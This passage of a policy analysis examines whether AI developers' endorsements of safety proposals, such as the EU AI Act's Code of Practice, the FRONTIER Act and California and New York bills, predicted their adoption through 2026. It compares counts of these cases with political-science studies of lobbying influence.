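In one sense, the AI Act did not need developers' endorsement, because it could take effect without any company signing it. When Meta refused to sign the Code almost a year after the Act entered into force, it kept all its duties under the Act. The signatures of August 2025 came too late to explain why the EU had passed the law.

The conclusion is much weaker for the Code. Of the best-known American developers, only Meta refused all of it. If Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had also refused, the AI Office would have had to judge a different method of compliance from each of them, or the Commission would have had to write common rules in a few weeks. The Act would still have been law without their agreement, but it would have been harder to apply, and the companies would have had more chances to dispute what it required.

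It is also unclear whether the drafters weakened the Code to get that agreement. If they removed demanding provisions in exchange for signatures, much as California's legislators cut SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, the developers' consent mattered a good deal. The drafters did drop the performance indicators, but that alone does not show that they did so to get signatures.

A developer can still withhold its models from Europe, which is a stronger refusal than declining to sign. The Commission evidently had this in mind when it promised to work closely with signatories so that they could keep putting models on the European market "without delays". Meta and Google both warned that the Code could slow AI in Europe, much as companies had warned California. Such warnings can influence when a regulator investigates and how much it fines, even though the law does not depend on companies'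 consent.

Politicians can also change a law after passing it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that a package of amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, but the delay shows that a company that loses the argument over a law may get another chance to influence it before it is fully in force.

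The strongest test of the European approach would be a dispute that the Commission and a developer could not settle by negotiation. For instance, the Commission might find Meta's own method of controlling systemic risk inadequate and order Meta to change it. If Meta complied, or paid a fine that the court upheld, that would show that a determined refusal can fail. If the Commission instead accepted safeguards much weaker than the Code describes, other developers would have a reason to withdraw their signatures.

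## Federal proposals that developers backed and Washington did not enact

The European Union applied its AI Act to Meta without Meta's agreement. In Washington, several developers have asked for binding rules, but Congress has passed none. On 2 December 2026, Keith still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

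Endorsement therefore isn't enough to get a federal law passed. But developers often endorsed regulation in general without committing to a particular bill, so these cases are weaker evidence of what would happen if they united behind a finished bill.

### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He had raised licensing in his prepared testimony, so he wasn't just agreeing to a suggestion from the senators. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs. IBM's witness saw no need for a new agency.

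In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published their own framework for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Brad Smith of Microsoft welcomed it.

Neither house voted on a licensing law. The framework was a short list of principles, and someone still had to turn it into a bill that both parties could accept. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, held private forums on AI that autumn, and the roadmap he published with three colleagues in May 2024 left the drafting to committees. President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

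OpenAI's support for licensing didn't last either. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that a system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". Licensing had lost its best-known industry supporter before any licensing bill came to a vote.

### Regulation in general and a bill in particular

A developer that calls for AI regulation without saying which rules or enforcement it would accept gives a general endorsement. It gives a specific endorsement when it backs an identified text, including the penalties and the official who would enforce it.

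On 9 September 2026, OpenAI made a general endorsement by calling for mandatory national safety rules and a specific one by endorsing California's SB 813. A general endorsement commits a company to little, since it can still oppose every bill that would put the idea into practice. The endorsement may still be sincere, because a company can want regulation and have good reasons to dislike the early drafts.

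General endorsements also make companies look more united than they are. Several AI chief executives seemed to agree that month on the need for regulation, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic was sceptical of them.

Support for a national standard can also be support for getting rid of state laws. The two are hard to separate when a bill would do both, so this section starts with a measure that would only have gotten rid of state laws.

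### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure would have removed safety rules without adding any, so it serves here only as a comparison. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The developers had disagreed about it:

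- Anthropic: opposed. Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument".
- Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: in favour, according to the Financial Times, which reported that lobbyists acting for them were urging the Senate to pass it. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources.
- OpenAI: sympathetic to the aim. In March 2025 it had asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That isn't the same as endorsing this text.
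- xAI: unclear. Elon Musk attacked the budget bill, but mainly for its cost.

The margin makes the ban look less popular than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had objected to the original. She then withdrew her support, and once the ban was clearly going to fail, Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, some of the richest companies in the world had apparently lobbied a Republican Senate for the ban and lost. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed it, which gave Republican senators a reason unrelated to AI companies to vote against it.

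The Trump administration then pursued the same aim without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of them is a statute. The developer xAI and the Justice Department also each sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that the privacy group EPIC considered much weaker. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although the state could have had its own reasons for it.

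### A vetting order, postponed and then signed

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review before release. The plan followed the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described the order as so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

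Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. Semafor attributed this to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Its sources said the three had appealed to officials who wanted AI to develop faster. A source for Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was simpler: Trump "just hates regulation". The accounts could both be true, since Trump would have been easier to persuade if he already disliked regulation. Both rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted credit for the result.

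But Trump signed a version of the postponed order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Fortune reported that it lets the government spend up to a month vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release. The White House stressed that developers would share their models voluntarily and said, in a post that Fortune quotes, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

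This therefore counts as a case of adoption. Two developers backed the plan, and the heads of two others helped to delay it by twelve days before the government went ahead. Someone could cite either the delay or the signing as evidence that developers decide such things. The order left each company free to decline, as did the accord that Trump signed with six companies in September. Persuading this administration to accept a voluntary scheme was evidently much easier than getting a law through Congress.

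### A letter from the companies' own staff

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the pace of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies.

A letter from employees is only partly an outside proposal. Staff can ask for things their managers have refused, and may risk their jobs by doing so. But they also know the company's plans, often own shares in it, and have probably made the same arguments in meetings. A company that endorses its own employees' letter may have been persuaded by it, may have agreed all along, or may want to keep people who would be hard to replace. Its endorsement therefore doesn't show that a government or nonprofit could have influenced the company in the same way.

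The companies' endorsement didn't persuade the administration. By October, Trump had dismissed the many calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Who could stop a model

The bills of 2026 addressed who may order a developer to stop and on what evidence, a question that a general call for regulation can avoid. Developers had a practical interest in the answer. CNA reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. LawAI, a legal think tank, had complained that existing powers over models were legally doubtful, were never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. A developer might well prefer a stronger power with clear rules to a vague one.

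Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the bar for a catastrophe at the same level of harm as SB 53. The procedure would run as follows:

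- Provisional order: the secretary makes a preliminary finding and suspends the model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- Hearing: the developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
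- Final order: the secretary makes a full written finding and suspends the model for up to 90 days, which can be renewed on new findings.
- Court review: a federal court in Washington, D.C. can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The developer asks for a hearing on 11 March and loses on 10 April, and the order lapses on 15 April unless a final one replaces it. Until there is a final order, courts may review the suspension only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A harmless model could therefore be out of use for six weeks on the secretary's judgement alone. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

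Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, reverses the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt the model. This would better protect developers from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the court considered the case. A delay of a few hours would make little difference to most risks, but a few weeks might be too long for a model that had already escaped its developer's control.

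| | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate negotiators' draft, September | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what grounds | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The model is unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
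| Sources of danger covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Not specified in early reports | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control |
| State laws | Overridden on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden in the same three areas |

The House bill and Anthropic's draft would both stop other federal officials from suspending a model on these grounds. This may be the most valuable clause for Anthropic, given what had happened to it in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had come near the harm thresholds. The power to suspend a model could still be useful, because both bills cover harm a model might do next, and a break-in that did little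 damage could be evidence of a much larger risk. But the government would have to rely on a forecast, which a developer could dispute.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in two respects. The largest developers would need a government-licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions were adequate, in addition to a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

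Its definition of adequate precautions is less reassuring. It requires only that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could justify a riskier model by predicting larger benefits, and nobody knows how to measure the benefits or the risk well.

Charlie Bullock, who works at LawAI, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic supported regulation in general and wanted a federal power to stop dangerous models, but the power it drafted was narrower than what two members of Congress had already proposed. The proposal also can't show whether developers' support helps outsiders' proposals, because Anthropic wrote it itself.

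### State laws as the price of a federal one

All three texts would override state laws. Obernolte had wanted this from the start. According to LawAI, he spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Their first draft, in June, would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The trade group TechNet called that draft a "constructive starting point" in its statement on the later bill.

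The July bill was narrower, but its section on state laws had no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws on children's safety, privacy and business use of AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law all deal mainly with the three barred subjects. Some of their provisions might survive, depending on whether a court took "new" to mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or duties that states adopt later.

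Anthropic's position on state laws was consistent, though also convenient for the company. It had opposed the 2025 ban, which offered no federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and it presumably thinks its own draft is strong enough. Critics can accept that principle and still disagree about what counts as a strong law.

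Safety groups wanted to keep the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill was better than the June draft but would still displace state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. On 16 September, twenty organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum terms, which ARI (2026) published. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

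The Senate draft did not meet at least the last of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. So many of the outsiders who had called for regulation distrusted the plan that OpenAI supported most warmly. If it had passed, Anthropic and the safety groups might have considered it a defeat.

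### Why nothing passed before the midterms

For about a week in September, a law looked possible. The Hugging Face attack was recent, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone.

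Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the main obstacles. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past election day. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had published the licensing framework three years earlier, asked for a vote on a milder bill that would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They did not get the vote before the recess.

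The FRONTIER Act had not advanced by early September either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the support of a legislature in Sacramento that already wanted to act, but the president and the Speaker in Washington didn't, and public statements from two companies were not enough to change that. A united industry might have done more. Trump listened to Musk and Zuckerberg in May, and a joint request from every frontier developer for a specific bill would have been harder to dismiss. But such a request was unlikely while OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the Senate talks.

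### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities from January 2027 at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

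These majorities don't guarantee a law. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release, which is close to what the twenty organisations asked for.

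The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, and Trahan is already rewriting it. On 19 November she published a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she also wants wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

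Her rewrite would be a better test of developers' support than anything in 2026, because it would keep the July bill's federal duties but withdraw much of the relief from state laws that companies were offered in return. If OpenAI or Anthropic endorses it by name before a committee votes, that will be good evidence that the company wants the safety rules themselves. If they only repeat that America needs a national standard, escaping state laws will look like a large part of the July bill's appeal, though a company could also object to the new audits for other reasons.

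## Whether endorsement predicts adoption across all the cases

In a simple count, developers' endorsement predicts adoption well. Eight of the nine outside proposals that developers backed succeeded, compared with two of the six that they did not back. But five of those eight were pledges or codes, which a company adopts by signing. When someone other than the companies had to decide, three of the four backed proposals succeeded, compared with two of the five others, and reading two California bills differently removes most of that gap.

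### The cases side by side

A proposal counts as backed in the table if more frontier developers favoured it than opposed it while its outcome was still open. It counts as unbacked if more opposed it or if none is known to have favoured it. It counts as divided if equal numbers favoured and opposed it, or if developers disagreed about a proposal that legislators had not yet decided. A trade group's opposition does not count as opposition by its members.

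| Proposal | Developers' position while the outcome was open | Group | Who had to act | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Willing to sign | Backed | Developers | Adopted |
| Responsible scaling policies, 2023 | Anthropic first, then others | Backed | Developers | Adopted by twelve companies |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | No leading developer in favour | Unbacked | Developers | Failed |
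| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Willing to sign | Backed | Developers | Adopted |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Most in favour, Meta against | Backed | Developers | Adopted |
| White House accord, 2026 | Willing to sign | Backed | Developers | Adopted |
| Federal licensing, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft in favour of the idea | Backed | Congress | Failed |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Industry against | Unbacked | EU legislators | Enacted |
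| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against, Musk in favour, Anthropic lukewarm | Unbacked | Legislature and governor | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic in favour, none openly against | Backed | Legislature and governor | Enacted after cuts |
| Ban on superintelligence, 2025 | No leading developer in favour | Unbacked | Governments | Failed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | No public support until the signing | Unbacked | Legislature and governor | Enacted after cuts |
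| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Backed | Legislature and governor | Enacted |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Anthropic in favour, OpenAI only after the votes | Backed | Legislature and governor | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | None known to have endorsed it by name | Unbacked | Congress | Not enacted |
| Federal vetting order, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly for, the heads of Meta and xAI against | Divided | President | Signed after a delay |
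| Senate negotiators' draft, 2026 | OpenAI supportive, Anthropic sceptical | Divided | Congress | Not enacted |
| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Anthropic at odds with OpenAI and Google | Divided | Legislature | Undecided in September |

The table counts SB 813 and AB 1405 as one case because they were companion bills. It omits the 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws and Illinois SB 3444 because they were not safety proposals. It also omits Anthropic's own draft bill, the letter from AI companies' employees, and the milder bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, on which the developers' positions are unclear.

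The entry for the AI Act is the least precise. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry fought the Act's regulation of general-purpose AI, but "industry" there includes more than the frontier developers.

### Two counts and two disputed bills

Without the three divided proposals, fifteen remain. Developers backed nine of them, and eight of those nine succeeded (89%). Two of the six unbacked proposals succeeded (33%), a gap of 56 percentage points.

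In six of the fifteen cases, the outcome was the developers' own decision to sign or refuse. Removing those leaves nine proposals that a legislature, governor or other authority had to approve. Three of the four that developers backed succeeded (75%), compared with two of the five they did not back (40%), so the gap in success rates falls to 35 percentage points.

Two of these nine are hard to classify. In the table, Anthropic's letter to Newsom on SB 1047 counts as less than support, which leaves only Musk in favour. But Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a committee analysis listed Meta as having concerns rather than as an opponent. If Anthropic is counted as a supporter and Meta is not counted as an opponent, two developers supported the bill and two opposed it, so it belongs with the divided cases.

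Anthropic was the only developer that openly supported SB 53, while trade groups fought the bill. If those groups spoke for Google and Meta, two developers opposed the bill and one supported it, so SB 53 counts as an unbacked proposal.

| Count | Backed proposals adopted | Unbacked proposals adopted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 56 |
| Without cases where signing is adopting | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 35 |
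| The same, with SB 1047 as divided | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 25 |
| The same, with SB 53 as partly opposed | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 17 |
| The same, with both changes | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 7 |

With both changes, the gap is so small that a different decision by one governor could have reversed it.

Other judgements would widen the gap. OpenAI supported licensing as an idea but never backed a finished bill, so someone could reasonably drop that case. Every remaining backed proposal succeeded, so the gap would grow from 35 points to 60. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. If that late endorsement counted, four of five backed proposals would have succeeded, against one of four others, a gap of 55 points. But counting it would be a mistake, because the legislature had passed the bill six months earlier.

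### Why a significance test would mislead

Chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Of the nine proposals that needed someone else's approval, five succeeded. If those successes had fallen at random, the four backed proposals would have had at least three of them in 45 of the 126 possible arrangements, or 36% of the time.

The same calculation for all fifteen cases gives 235 arrangements out of 5,005, or just under 5%. Many researchers would call that significant, but the result depends a good deal on the pledges.

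Neither percentage is very reliable, because the calculation assumes that the cases are a fair sample of independent decisions. The cases are proposals that attracted attention, often because a developer had commented on them. State legislators have probably introduced many AI safety bills that died in committee without any developer commenting. Counting those bills as failures without endorsement would make endorsement look more important.

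The decisions also influenced one another. Newsom vetoed one of Wiener's bills and signed its successor, which New York and Illinois then used as a model. Treating these as separate trials overstates the evidence. Anyone who classifies a company's position today also knows whether the bill passed, which makes it tempting to call a lukewarm letter support if it did and opposition if it failed.

### Counting provisions instead of bills

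In a count of bills, SB 53 counts as fully adopted even though legislators cut it heavily. The next table therefore counts provisions instead, for the four state bills that placed safety duties directly on frontier developers: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315.

| Provision | Bills that included it at some stage | Bills in which it became law | Developers' attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
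| Published safety framework | All four | 3 | Leading developers already had one |
| Incident reports | All four | 3 | Accepted in principle, with disputes over deadlines |
| Annual audits | SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 | 1 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour in Illinois |
| Liability for failing to take reasonable care | SB 1047 | 0 | Meta worried about it, Anthropic wanted it narrower |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model, or a duty to be able to shut it down | SB 1047, RAISE Act | 0 | No developer known to have asked for it |

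The frameworks and incident reports, which developers were willing to accept, became law in six of eight attempts, or 75%. Audits, liability and the power to halt a model became law in one of six, or 17%. The gap is 58 points, compared with 35 for whole bills, so counting provisions gives a different answer from counting bills. For example, the RAISE Act counts as a bill that outsiders passed without developers' public backing, but it lost its ban on releasing dangerous models before it passed.

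The classification of audits is the most debatable, because Anthropic never asked California to remove them from SB 1047. If audits are counted among the provisions that developers accepted, seven of those eleven provisions were adopted, compared with none of the other three, which would support the same conclusion.

This is still weak evidence of influence. The fourteen attempts come from only four bills, and a single veto defeated all five provisions of SB 1047. Developers tend to accept duties they can easily meet, and a cautious governor may prefer the same duties for his own reasons. Europe is also an exception. The AI Act lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases, and legislators passed it over the industry's objections.

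### What larger studies of lobbying found

Political scientists have studied the influence of lobbying across much larger sets of issues. To avoid choosing memorable cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each about their most recent issue. This produced 98 issues, some famous and some obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

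The side with more resources won about half the time, with the figure ranging from 45% to 56% depending on the resource. It was 47% for campaign contributions and 52% for lobbying spending. Wealthy groups often had poorer allies, and when one side mobilised, the other tended to do the same.

Defending existing policy was a much greater advantage. After four years, nothing had changed on about six issues in ten. Three of the five unbacked AI proposals failed, which is about the same rate. The comparison is rough, because an issue is not the same as a bill, but it suggests that the failure of an unbacked safety bill needs no special explanation, since most attempts to change policy fail. A developer that wants no new law also has an advantage, because it needs only one of several decision-makers to refuse.

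The main objection to the study, which its authors raise themselves, is that existing policy may already reflect what powerful groups won earlier. A side that wins only half its current fights may therefore have done very well overall. There had been few earlier fights over frontier AI policy, but the absence of rules in 2023 suited companies that did not want any. The study also measured resources rather than the effect of a company's stated position.

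In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy included in national polls between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each took effect within four years. They recorded which of the most powerful interest groups and industries favoured or opposed each change, and estimated the effect of those positions separately from that of public opinion.

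The model's predicted chance of adoption was 16% when five groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47% when groups were strongly in favour. Business groups together had almost twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24), mainly because more of them were active on each issue. One business group had about as much effect as one membership group.

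Applied to AI, these results suggest that developers' support should help, but a backed bill can still easily fail, as federal licensing did. They also suggest that one developer's endorsement helps less than an industry's. Anthropic alone supported SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it, so based only on the number of supporters and opponents, the model would not have predicted that the bill would pass.

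Bashir (2015), the best-known criticism of the study, focuses on its most famous claim, that average citizens have almost no influence once the preferences of the affluent are taken into account. The two groups' preferences are so similar (a correlation of 0.78) that the method has difficulty separating their effects. Bashir simulated data in which citizens had an effect more than half as large as that of the affluent, and in over a fifth of the trials the method still estimated essentially no effect for citizens. His criticism largely does not apply to the estimate for business groups, although he also notes that the whole model explains less than 10% of the variation in outcomes.

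A more important weakness for the AI cases is that a group's success rate measures its influence only if the group takes positions without regard to its chances of winning. Gilens and Page make this point about an earlier study of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but their own data has the same problem to some extent, since interest groups choose which issues to take positions on. OpenAI made an especially safe choice when it endorsed SB 813 after the legislature had passed it.

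### When business loses in Europe

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that business lost more often than it won. They studied 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials placed each company or group's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and what would have happened if the proposal had failed.

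The researchers scored each participant by how much closer the outcome was to its preference than failure would have been. The score is |x − R| − |x − O|, where x is the participant's preference, R the result of failure and O the outcome. One issue was a limit on tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no tightening (0), which was also the result of failure. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the outcome was 75. The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

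Across all the issues, 39% of business participants gained more than five points, compared with 65% of citizen groups. Business did better when there was little conflict. It also scored higher when the European Parliament was only consulted (about 24 on average) than when the Parliament was a full co-legislator (−3).

The AI Act fits this pattern because it was a contested law that the Parliament helped write. The Code of Practice was closer to the conditions that suit business, since experts and officials worked out technical details and companies had direct contact with the regulator. This evidence suggests that developers had a better chance of shaping the Code than of stopping the Act.

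The main criticism is that the study begins only once the Commission has made a proposal. In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this first among the objections to their own finding. If companies had already persuaded officials to leave something out of the proposal, the study would not record a victory. Similarly, a company that wants nothing to change can never score above zero. The researchers removed all such participants as a check, and their results held. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, they conclude that business is no more influential there than other interests.

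### Getting what one asked for

Dür and colleagues measured preference attainment, which compares what a group wanted with what it got. They say this differs from influence, because a group can get what it wanted by luck.

The deadline for reporting safety incidents shows why it is hard to tell whether a developer's request caused a change. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to allow 15 days rather than 72 hours. Legislators refused, but a year later SB 53 allowed 15 days for most incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, may have remembered Anthropic's request, responded to other companies, or decided for himself that 72 hours was too short.

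A developer can also influence a law without getting the outcome it wants. For example, a developer might want no law at all, which is 0 on the scale, and lobby against a bill that would otherwise have passed at 90. If the bill passes at 50, the developer scores −50, a loss, even though it moved the law by 40 points. Developers who disliked SB 53 but got it weakened would look like losers on this measure.

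Dür and colleagues reply that luck alone would not make some types of group systematically more successful than others. That rules out pure chance, but a group can also succeed consistently because it wants what officials already want. They partly explain the citizen groups' success this way, since those groups were often allies of the Commission and the Parliament. Anthropic may have been in a similar position with Newsom, who wanted a moderate AI law he could sign.

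### Proposals nobody made

All these methods start with a proposal that somebody made. If a senator leaves out a licensing requirement because developers would fight it, there is no bill to count and no company has to oppose anything.

A few such proposals could change the results a great deal. If legislators had quietly abandoned ten ideas because they expected developers to refuse them, adding these to the nine cases that somebody else had to approve would lower the success rate of unbacked proposals from two in five to two in fifteen, or 13%. The gap between backed and unbacked proposals would widen from 35 points to 62. But legislators also abandon ideas that developers would have accepted, because nobody else is interested or another bill seems more urgent. Adding those would lower the success rate of backed proposals and narrow the gap.

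Some evidence about this hidden stage comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts said that the industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The experts said that companies steer discussion towards some risks and away from others, and supply the standards and measurements that regulators then use. Most of them worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out competitors.

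The study has clear limits. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They may also have prompted some of the answers by showing the experts a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and the interviews took place before any of the state bills in the table reached a final vote.

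In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The two most common categories were influencing how people discuss AI and avoiding or contesting existing laws. Among the arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest is at stake, both of which OpenAI used against SB 1047. The catalogue shows which methods companies use, but not how often they work. To estimate that, the researchers would also need cases in which companies made the same arguments and legislators ignored them.

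People who draft bills are best placed to identify the missing proposals. A researcher could ask sponsors and their staff which clauses they removed before introducing a bill, and whether they did so because of developers, the governor, cost or legal advice. Only two of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews were with people who had worked in government, one current and one former congressional staffer.
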